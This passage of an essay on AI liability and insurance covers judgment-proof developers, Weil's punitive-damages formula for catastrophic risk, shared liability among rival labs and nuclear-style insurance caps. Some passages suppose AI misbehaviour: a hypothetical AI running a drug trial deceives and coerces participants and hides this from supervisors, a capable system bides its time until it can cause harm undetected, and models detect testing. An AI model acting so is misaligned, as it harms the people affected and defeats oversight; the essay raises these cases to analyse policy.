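The sum of care and expected harm, *x* + 10*e*^(−*x*), is lowest when 10*e*^(−*x*) = 1, so efficient care costs $2.30 billion and leaves a 0.2% probability of harm. Now suppose the developer owns $100 billion and would have to pay for all the harm it could afford. It counts only $100 billion of the $500 billion harm, so it minimises *x* + 2*e*^(−*x*) and spends $0.69 billion. That leaves a probability of 1%, five times the efficient level. Another $1.61 billion of care would prevent $4 billion of expected harm, but $3.2 billion of that benefit would go to the victims.

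The result depends on how much the developer owns and on which liability rule applies.

| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Care under negligence | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | 2% | $0 | 2% |
| $100 billion | $0.69 billion | 1% | $0.69 billion | 1% |
| $200 billion | $1.39 billion | 0.5% | $2.30 billion | 0.2% |
| $500 billion | $2.30 billion | 0.2% | $2.30 billion | 0.2% |

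A negligence rule works better for the developer with $200 billion. If it spends $2.30 billion, it owes nothing after an accident. If it spends $1.39 billion, it also expects to pay $1 billion in damages, for a total of $2.39 billion, so being careful is slightly cheaper. The same is true of any developer with more than about $184 billion. Below that level, being careless and risking bankruptcy is cheaper.

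This advantage assumes that courts know what efficient care is and always recognise a failure to take it. If victims of a careless developer win only half the time, the developer with $200 billion goes back to spending $0.69 billion, and the one with $100 billion spends nothing. Weak rules and limited assets therefore make each other worse. A shield like SB 3444 could have the same effect on a much richer company, because it would remove the financial reason to take more care than the shield required.

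The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out an effect in the opposite direction, which Trout describes. If an accident bankrupts a company, the company would have lost the money it spent on prevention anyway, so care costs it slightly less than it seems. In the example, this raises spending by the developer with $100 billion by only about $3 million. The effect is small because the accident is unlikely, and it would be even smaller for a rarer disaster.

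Real companies behave somewhat as Shavell's theory predicts. Trout reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. But the theory is based only on the money a company has, not its future profits, so it probably overstates how careless a valuable company would be.

### Which developers could pay?

Trout examined whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions.

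Many startups would probably have gone bankrupt. Mistral was worth about $6 billion and had about $30 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and had about $2 billion in revenue. Trout thought it might survive if investors put in more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion but which had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024. Much of what these companies own is hard to sell to pay victims. Their value lies in algorithms, reputation and skilled staff, and the staff can leave for a rival.

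Trout considered xAI financially safer than its revenue suggested, partly because Elon Musk was behind it. But Musk's fortune is a weak guarantee for victims, because shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's damages. He could let xAI go bankrupt and lose only what he had invested.

Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem, but concluded that other distortions, such as the race for market share, mattered more. He thinks neither OpenAI's Sam Altman nor Musk would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but it fits his finding that $20 billion is not a large sum for most of the leading developers.

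Trout's $20 billion bill has become smaller relative to developers' resources since then. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That round alone would more than cover the bill. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $20 billion in less than four months. Both companies have heavy expenses, but either could probably raise the money.

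A bill of $500 billion, the size of the failure in the examples, gives a different result.

| Developer | Could it pay $20 billion in mid-2025? | Could it pay $500 billion in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Possibly, by selling shares and assets or paying over several years |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Only if it kept more than a third of a $1.4 trillion valuation |
| Anthropic | Doubtful | Doubtful, since the bill is more than seven years' revenue |
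| Smaller startups such as Mistral | No | No |

The large companies would find even this difficult. Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). If it could give victims that much each year instead of investing it, paying $500 billion would take more than two years. A large company might also keep its AI work in a subsidiary, and victims could then struggle to reach any of the parent's money.

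OpenAI's valuation is an even less reliable source of compensation, because a disaster caused by its model could destroy much of the expected profits on which that valuation is based. If OpenAI were worth $1.4 trillion before the disaster, a fall of more than 64% would leave it worth less than the $500 billion it owed. At the March valuation, a fall of more than 41% would be enough.

Higher valuations weaken the judgment-proof argument for disasters of this size. In the model, a developer that could really lose $500 billion would take efficient care. But higher valuations weaken the argument much less for the worst cases. Friedman cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an accident did that much harm, a developer with $1.4 trillion at stake under strict liability would leave it about 11 times as likely as it would be with efficient care.

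## How could liability be redesigned for catastrophic harm?

No court can collect $16 trillion from a company worth $1.4 trillion, so clearer rules about fault would still leave the largest harms mostly uncompensated. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller harm occurs. Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the liable company could not. US nuclear power law caps what the industry pays and leaves losses above the cap to victims and taxpayers.

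### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Gabriel Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI. Under strict liability, Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, your neighbour must pay if his pet tiger bites off your hand, however carefully he kept it. Negligence cases focus on precautions, and nobody yet knows which precautions would make a very capable system reliably safe. After a road accident, Weil says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

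Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence. A court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise decide that a developer should not have released a model at all. He found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks that argument would invite punitive damages.

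Strict liability would provide only ordinary compensation, which a bankrupt company can't pay after a catastrophe. Weil's more original idea concerns smaller accidents. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some participants and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm.

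The jury awards $10 million in compensation. It also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million in punitive damages. The company was lucky, because a system that would deceive people for one drug trial might instead have waited and done something much worse.

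Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*S* is one victim's punitive damages. *N* is the expected harm from uninsurable risks, which are risks of harm too large for victims to collect damages or for any insurer to cover. *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.

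*E*ₚ is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If the same precautions reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity across the compensable harms.

Suppose the clinical trial injured two groups of patients, with $5 million of harm to each. The system deceived one group into joining, and the other group received the wrong dose because of a simple arithmetic error. Preventing deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so the first group's elasticity is 1. The second group's is 0.2, and the average is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the others would share about $0.33 billion.

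Even an award of $0.33 billion would far exceed the $5 million of harm that the plaintiffs suffered. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses legislation that would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The developer would pay the same amount, so its incentives would not change.

### How large would the award have to be?

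Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe, but ordinary compensation makes the developer account for only the $1 million.

The developer has only a 1% chance of facing a court over the smaller accident. For its expected punitive damages to be $100 million, the court would have to award $10 billion, which is 100 times the compensation. Weil's formula gives the same figure, since *N* is $100 million, *C*ₚ is $100 million and *C*ₜ is $1 million.

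If the catastrophe has probability *q* and does harm *H*, and the smaller accident has probability *p*, the award has to be *qH/p*, which grows quickly as the smaller accident becomes rarer.

| Chance of the $100 million accident | Punitive damages needed | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | 10 |
| 1% | $10 billion | 100 |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | $1 trillion | 10,000 |

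In the last row, the payment problem is as severe as it was originally. A developer with assets of *A* can pay the award only if the smaller accident is at least *H/A* times as likely as the catastrophe. For a company with $100 billion in assets, the smaller accident must be at least 10 times as likely as a $1 trillion catastrophe, or 160 times as likely as a $16 trillion one.

OpenAI could probably pay $10 billion, but a startup worth $6 billion could not. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, below Trout's estimate of $20 billion. Weil would start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable and raise it for any developer that proved it could insure more. If a developer bought $100 billion of coverage, its punitive damages would be based only on the risk of harm above that amount.

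The $2 billion award in the clinical trial example is also too small unless the developer was certain to end up in court over an accident like that one, because the award equals *N*. In the new example, an award equal to *N* would be $100 million. The developer would expect to pay 1% of that, or $1 million, against a catastrophic risk that costs society $100 million. In the post, Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. These readings differ by a factor of 100 here, and a statute would have to specify which one applies.

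A damages award close to everything a developer owns could also be dangerous. Ramakrishnan warns that a company awaiting a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A frontier developer could respond by racing even faster.

### Can a jury put a price on a near miss?

A jury needs a value for *N* to apply the formula, and Weil suggests calculating one from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would take it. If these are 10% and 0.1%, the probability of catastrophe by that route is 0.01%. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the route adds $100 million to *N*. The total is a lower bound, because evaluators won't think of every route.

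The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person could have before deployment. Weil doesn't want the estimate to rise because the accident is evidence that the system was badly flawed all along, or to fall because the developer will probably now withdraw the system.

Experts disagree widely about such probabilities. If one side's expert puts the second figure at 0.1% and the other side's at 1%, the award in the example is either $10 billion or $100 billion. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether juries might just do what felt right. Weil replied that juries need only be roughly right and not systematically biased, because a developer responds to the damages it expects to pay.

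That reply works for a developer that can afford the highest awards. Suppose juries should award $10 billion, but award nothing half the time and $20 billion the other half. The average award is correct, but a developer with $15 billion expects to pay only $7.5 billion because it can't pay the larger award in full. Noise in awards therefore weakens the incentive for developers that can't cover the largest ones.

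The economist Robin Hanson suggested leaving juries less discretion by using a fixed formula, under which damages would rise with the number of danger signs an accident showed. Weil objects that signs such as self-improvement come in degrees, and that counting them all equally is arbitrary. He would welcome a formula whose inputs juries could estimate more easily, but he admits that nobody has one yet.

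His best defence is that every other policy also depends on an estimate of the risk. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas the jury has seen how the system failed. The comparison is fair, but a regulator can require a cheap and obviously useful test without deciding whether the risk is 0.01% or 0.1%, while a jury using the formula has to decide.

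### Removing the warnings and leaving the danger

A developer facing $10 billion awards for small accidents would work hard to prevent them. Weil worries that developers might do so without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

The formula partly guards against this. If the developer halves the chance of the $100 million accident to 0.5% but does not reduce the catastrophic risk, the punitive award doubles to $20 billion. Its expected punitive damages are still $100 million, so it saves only on compensation. But if it eliminates small accidents altogether, nobody can sue and the expected punitive damages fall to zero.

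Weil's proposal would also give developers a much stronger incentive to hide accidents. Today, a developer that conceals the $100 million accident avoids at most about $100 million in compensation. Under the proposal, it would avoid $10.1 billion. Developers disclosed many of the 2026 incidents weeks or months late, even without that added incentive.

Ramakrishnan describes how liability can reward the riskier way of releasing a model. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can keep logs that may later prove the model's part in a cyberattack. A model that anyone can download leaves no such logs, so victims find it harder to prove that a criminal used it. Under negligence, a jury might at least hold the decision to release a downloadable model against the developer, but under strict liability, choosing the safer release does not reduce the developer's liability.

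He suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to find and disclose the harm it caused, or that had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired evaluators could owe damages personally. He doubts these additions would be enough.

The most serious difficulty is a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident as a warning. A system capable of planning might behave well until it could cause great harm and get away with it. Weil concedes the point. He says his proposal requires each dangerous system to be likely to produce at least one warning before a catastrophe, not thousands. The warning need not actually happen, because a developer that expects one will take care to avoid it. Weil sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare. There is little evidence either way, and the table shows how much depends on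 whether they are.

### What would have to change in the law?

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Courts also worry that very large awards violate the defendant's constitutional right to fair treatment, known as due process. They have been reluctant to approve punitive awards that are a high multiple of compensation, and Weil's award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation.

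Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes. The economists Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, but Weil says courts ignored them. Many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way to condemn bad behaviour, so they think it wrong to impose them on a company that was not even careless. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. The constitutional question would remain, although Weil thinks a clear statute might help by giving developers fair warning.

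A bill limited to strict liability would avoid much of this trouble. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises model legislation from an advocacy group. A frontier developer would owe compensation, without proof of carelessness or of a defect, if its model caused any of the following within 12 months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
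- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that merely use the model would be exempt, and developers could not shift the liability onto them by contract. A developer that released a model for download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years.

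These thresholds are close to those in Illinois's SB 3444, which would excuse careless developers. This bill would instead make developers pay even if they had been careful.

But the bill would do little about the judgment-proof problem. The $100 million accident falls below the threshold, so the bill would add nothing where Weil wants the largest awards. Above the threshold, it might weaken the incentive for care. In the earlier example, a developer with $200 billion took less care under strict liability than under negligence, because under negligence a careful developer avoided ruinous damages. The Future of Life Institute would leave negligence claims available, but a careful developer would still owe the full amount under the new rule.

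Van der Merwe and colleagues worry instead that strict liability could stop developers from doing things that do outsiders more good than harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a downloadable model that helps a few hackers attack computers but helps many more people defend theirs. Its developer would pay for the attacks and earn nothing from the defences. Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, because excusing developers from paying for harm is a badly targeted subsidy. That is right in principle, but the reward would have to reach this developer and be roughly the right size, and a legislature that passed strict liability might never enact it.

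### Making rivals pay the rest

Under Friedman's proposal, if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer responsible, all the other frontier developers would have to pay what it could not. American states already run a similar system for insurers, in which the surviving companies cover claims on one that has failed.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes $500 billion of harm. Its three rivals owe the remaining $400 billion, divided according to how risky each one is. If their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, they owe $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion. Victims then recover all of their losses instead of a fifth, provided the rivals have the money.

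The rivals now have a reason to watch each other and to invest in safety research that the market neglects. If the first developer has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the three rivals' combined expected payment is $4 billion. A safety tool that halved that chance would reduce the expected payment by $2 billion, so the rivals would gain even if they spent $1.5 billion building the tool and gave it away.

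Free riding could still stop the rivals from building the tool. It saves them $1 billion, $0.6 billion and $0.4 billion, so none would build it alone and each would prefer that the others paid. Friedman expects developers to solve such problems by agreement. They might share safety tools, commit to outside audits, or set up a joint insurance fund with better terms for safer members, as many of the largest American law firms have done. A few companies can negotiate much more easily than ten million strangers, but any one company could still hold out.

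The reform gives the developer that causes the disaster no new reason to be careful, because the most it can lose is still its own $100 billion. Any improvement has to come through its rivals, who can offer it tools or money but have no power to inspect its models or delay a release.

Friedman also considers having rivals pay before the responsible developer runs out of money, in case its collapse would do further damage. This would create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the cost. If rivals took over after the first $50 billion, the developer with $100 billion would behave like the one with $50 billion, which spent nothing on care in the earlier example. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to the developer, which would restore some of its incentive to take care.

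He adds that moral hazard already exists, because a judgment-proof company leaves its victims with the losses it can't pay for. Making rivals pay instead at least puts those losses on companies that understand the danger and might do something about it.

The method of setting shares needs more work. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue from AI products, which he compares to the charges that American banks pay for deposit insurance. All three inputs measure a developer's size, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. Testing its models better would not reduce a developer's share.

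Rivals that cooperate on safety might also cooperate on prices, or agree on standards that keep newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive American antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A narrow exemption could cover shared tests and tools without allowing companies to fix prices. An exemption for agreements to slow releases would be harder to write. Such agreements may be the most useful for safety, but they also most resemble an ordinary cartel.

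Developers that had to pay each other's damages would have an even stronger motive to hide a rival's failures than nuclear companies had after Three Mile Island, and they might help a rival that was at fault win in court. This would be worse than high prices, because Friedman's scheme depends on courts finding someone liable and could make such findings less likely.

Sharing liability also raises the total that developers can pay, but only up to their combined wealth. Five equally wealthy developers that cover each other's liabilities can pay five times as much as one, which would still cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion.

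### The nuclear bargain

The American nuclear industry has used a capped version of shared liability for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, money for victims of a reactor accident comes in two layers. As of 2024, each plant had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If the harm exceeded that, the owners of every reactor in the country would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress would decide what further help to give.

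Many other countries make a nuclear reactor's operator strictly and exclusively liable, so victims need not prove fault or work out which supplier made the faulty part. The American system achieves much the same result because the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable, and operators give up most of their defences after a serious accident.

The arrangement gives victims a quick and certain payment, but only up to the cap. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that capping liability does not cap the harm. If an AI disaster cost $500 billion, a $16 billion fund would cover about 3% of the losses.

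The cap would also remove most of a developer's financial reason to take care. In the earlier example, a developer whose liability was capped at $16 billion would spend nothing on precautions, and an accident would be ten times as likely as with efficient care. A federal regulator keeps reactors safe, so the Act never relied on liability to do so.

This is why Weil rejects the Act as a model for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a regulator can write the rules and weaker liability is acceptable. Nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He also notes that the rules that accompanied the Act almost entirely stifled nuclear power after 1974, even though it has proved much safer than coal or gas.

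Kierans and colleagues see more promise in using the liability cap as a reward. A developer could earn limited liability by documenting its safety work thoroughly and getting a federal body to certify it. This is better than SB 3444, which would let a developer write its own protocol. It would still rely on the certifier to recognise adequate safety, and if the certifier could do that reliably, there would be less need for liability.

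### Should liability be at the centre?

Weil presents his proposal as the centrepiece of AI governance. Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a supporting role and say that if we had to choose, "we should probably choose" administrative regulation.

Much of the disagreement is about what regulators and developers each know. Weil points out that a regulator has to know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. Liability leaves the decision about what to do to developers, who understand their systems best. It also rewards developers for discovering new safety methods, whereas rules mostly enforce existing ones.

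Van der Merwe and colleagues reply that liability restrains companies only as far as they believe their work is risky, so it restrains the most overconfident developers least. This is another instance of the unilateralist's curse. A rule that bound every developer would apply however optimistic they were. Weil responds by proposing compulsory insurance, which would involve an insurer that has money at stake and is less enthusiastic than the developer. He accepts that this is partly a form of regulation.

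He also describes what liability can't do. The table combines the limits from that article with those in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024).

| Problem | Why liability fails | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety research | Rivals can use the results without paying | Prizes, subsidies and public funding |
| The race between developers | Paying for harm doesn't remove the reward for winning | Antitrust exemptions and international coordination |
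| Disinformation and election interference | The harm rarely supports a lawsuit | Other policies |
| Published models that help rivals catch up | The chain of causes is too long | Perhaps direct regulation of open release |
| Catastrophes without warnings | There is no earlier case in which to award punitive damages | Other policies |
| Developers based abroad | They may own nothing in the victims' country | Treaties to enforce each other's judgments |
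| Theft of models by foreign states | Developers may be unable to prevent it | Security rules and government help |
| Use of AI by governments | Officials respond more to politics than to damages | AI systems designed to obey the law |

Some of these gaps are minor, but the race is a large part of the problem. In Gan's model, making each developer take into account all the danger it created for the industry more than halved the probability of catastrophe, but a common speed limit reduced it much further. If the model is even roughly right, perfect liability would greatly reduce the danger but still leave a lot of it.

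Ramakrishnan, who wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe, has since moved further from Weil's position. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that strict regulation might be premature and that governments should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and that independent parties needed legal power to check developers' safety work before any harm occurred. Weil still holds his position, and Harvard College (2026) announced a talk for that February in which he would defend liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance.

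Despite these labels, both sides want statutes to clarify liability, and both are wary of letting a developer escape it merely by following the rules. Weil's plan even needs a regulator to decide how much insurance a developer must carry before deploying each system.

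## Could insurers do part of a regulator's work?

An insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reason to prevent them. It can inspect its customers, charge the careless ones more, refuse to cover the worst and pay for safety research. But customers have less reason to take care when someone else pays for the harm, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance can therefore make accidents either rarer or more common.

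Suppose the boiler's owner has only $40,000. An explosion would do $100,000 of damage next door, but he can't lose more than he owns, so without insurance he spends $1,000 a year on safety instead of the efficient $2,000. The effect of insurance on his spending depends on the policy.

| Insurance | Spending on safety | Chance of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 6% |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | 10% |
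| Fixed premium, but he pays the first $30,000 of damage | $1,000 | 6% |
| Full cover at a premium equal to the expected harm | $2,000 | 4% |

A boiler owner with full cover at a fixed premium saves no money by spending on safety. If the insurer instead inspects the boiler and sets the premium equal to the expected harm, the owner's first $1,000 of safety spending cuts the premium by $4,000 and his second cuts it by $2,000. A third would cut it by only $500, so he stops at $2,000, which is the efficient level.

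He wouldn't choose to buy that last policy. Care and premium together would cost him $6,000 a year, while going uninsured costs him an expected $3,400, because the neighbour bears the rest. The law would have to make insurance compulsory for a company that can do more harm than it can pay for.

### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that their cover encourages. For this to happen, something must already be making companies take too little care, since otherwise insurers have nothing to correct. Insurers must also be able and willing to correct the problem.

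How much insurers could add depends most on the type of risk. Trout expects them to add little where accidents hurt customers, but sees much more room for improvement in rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Research on insurance buying suggests that people often treat a very small probability as zero, and studies of managers find similar biases. Insurers price such risks as their business, and regulators check that they can survive bad years. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to get through a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

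Older companies in industries that have had disasters tend to manage such risks better than young companies, so a startup with a confident founder has more to gain from an insurer's scrutiny.

An insurer that covers several rivals also has no stake in which of them wins the race. But Trout warns that premiums alone would not remove the advantage of being first, even if they matched the risk exactly. He expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety through conditions of coverage and research, but doubts that they would bring developers up to efficient care.

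Competition can discourage insurers from doing a regulator's work. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose customers to one that does not, and its rivals can copy any safety research it pays for. American car insurers avoided the second problem by jointly funding an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout considers such cooperation unusual, so he would prefer a single specialist insurer for AI catastrophes.

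He also thinks insurance works better with liability that doesn't depend on fault. When liability does depend on fault, insurers can save money by helping a policyholder argue that it wasn't to blame, and some have done so.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC did not fund his article, and he prefers a single insurer, ideally owned by the developers. Still, a law requiring AI insurance could bring business to companies like AIUC.

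### What do insurers cover now?

Most existing cover for AI accidents comes from policies that don't mention AI. A developer's professional liability policy might pay if its agent puts a bug in a customer's software, for example, and its general liability policy might pay if a product containing its model injures someone. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout reports that brokers expect silent cover to pay for most of the AI losses so far, such as those from false statements and copyright violations.

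Insurers are now stating explicitly whether they cover or exclude AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. It found no public position for most combinations. In the 461 where it found one, insurers claimed to cover the threat in about 53%, were silent in 27% and excluded it in 20%.

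The first figure is an upper bound because Leung and colleagues relied mainly on public marketing and filings and did not examine signed policies. An insurer may advertise cover for hallucinations but sell a policy that pays out for very few of them.

AI exclusions are also spreading. Since January 2026, American insurers that use the industry's standard forms have been able to add wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for several other kinds of business insurance, and Leung and colleagues count 39 of the 55 threats within it.

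The specialist policies are small. Armilla, one of the new AI insurers, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC advertises a limit of $50 million. The computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI was worth $100 million, twice AIUC's limit. These policies mostly serve businesses that sell or use AI, so they are a poor guide to what coverage a frontier developer could buy.

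The gap is much wider for catastrophes. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

Leung and colleagues found no product that covers many customers' losses from the failure of one widely used model. An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and each pays a premium of $10,000. If their accidents are independent, the insurer collects $10 million and expects about ten claims. But if all the losses would come from the failure of one model they share, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.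 The expected loss is still $10 million, but an insurer with only the premiums to pay from would go bankrupt if the model failed.

This worry is realistic because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They advise insurers to exclude losses from a model supplier's failure for now. That is sensible for insurers, but it would leave their customers uninsured against the kind of failure that could hurt them all at once.

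Both 2026 papers come from people with a stake in the market. Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers they discuss, but they work for AIFT, which sells "cybersecurity and insurance protection" for technologies including AI, according to Built In London's *AIFT*. Zawya reports that AIFT also tests AI systems by attacking them, so it could gain if insurers demanded such tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has four authors from AIUC and others from QBE, Generali, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every author necessarily endorses every claim. Its forecast that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 partly reflects the industry's hopes for its own product.

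### What happened with reactors and computer networks?

Private insurers covered American nuclear operators for harm to outsiders, but this did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Trout concedes that this counts against his case, although nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurers. He also cites evidence that the insurers made a real effort to monitor plants.

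He puts more weight on the insurer that the operators formed afterwards, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It is a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it. An operator can buy a NEIL policy only if it belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The institute's inspections now affect premiums, so a bad report raises an operator's insurance bill as well as embarrassing it.

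The institute also relied on the federal regulator's power. In one case it forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the regulator.

NEIL is an imperfect model for AI because it covers damage to its members' own plants and their lost output, while a separate insurer covers harm to outsiders. A reactor accident that endangers the neighbours will usually wreck the reactor too, so protecting the plant also protects the neighbours. But an AI agent can do enormous damage to outsiders while its developer's own computers run normally. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to outsiders before its members had the same reason to watch each other.

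The timing also casts doubt on Friedman's plan to make developers pay one another's unpaid damages, because a similar obligation hadn't been enough to prompt reactor owners to organize. Since 1975, US law had required them to share the cost of a large accident, but it collected their contributions only afterwards. Trout notes that the owners didn't form a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until they had suffered a major accident and begun paying premiums in advance.

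Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that it did little to improve security, and they treat this as a warning for AI. Their earlier paper with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describes part of the problem. After a breach, lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its findings out of court. This can also keep the findings from the engineers who could fix the fault and from insurers trying to learn which precautions work.

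Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers demand a structured technical report before settling a major claim. The report would help insurers learn, but victims' lawyers would want it too, so a developer would have the same reason as under negligence law to avoid writing things down.

Cyber insurers sell to a great many businesses, compete with one another and face attackers who keep changing their methods. By Trout's criteria, these are poor conditions for insurers to improve safety. A single mutual insurer covering a handful of frontier developers would avoid the first two problems, though AI probably changes even faster than hackers' methods. The cyber case is therefore a strong reason not to expect much from the ordinary AI policies now on sale, but a weaker reason to doubt a specialist catastrophe insurer.

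There is also some evidence for compulsory insurance. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of bankruptcy, insurance and environmental risk in drilling as evidence that a mandate can improve outcomes. Unlike AI catastrophes, however, oil well failures happen often enough for researchers to count them.

### Can anyone price a disaster that hasn't happened?

Insurers usually start a new line of business with small policies, then expand as they learn from claims what to charge. Trout and colleagues think this won't work for AI agents. The length of the tasks these agents can finish without help doubles about every four months, so last year's accident records describe systems that customers no longer use.

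Insurers have little record of AI losses to work from. Leung and colleagues found no published data on how losses develop over time for any of the new AI insurance products. A companion study by four of the five authors compared insurers' advertised cover with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products were advertised as covering model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three were advertised as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Reported incidents are not insurance claims, so the mismatch doesn't prove that insurers are charging the wrong prices, but it suggests that experience has had little influence on what they cover.

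Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of accident records. Insurers would pay specialists to attack a system and measure how often it fails, then set premiums accordingly, much as some insurers now have hackers test a company's network. This seems workable for an agent that handles refunds, because a tester can give it 10,000 requests and count the mistakes.

Testers can't observe a catastrophe even once. They can test for abilities that would make one possible, but estimating its probability from those abilities is a matter of judgement, which is even harder when models can detect that they are being tested.

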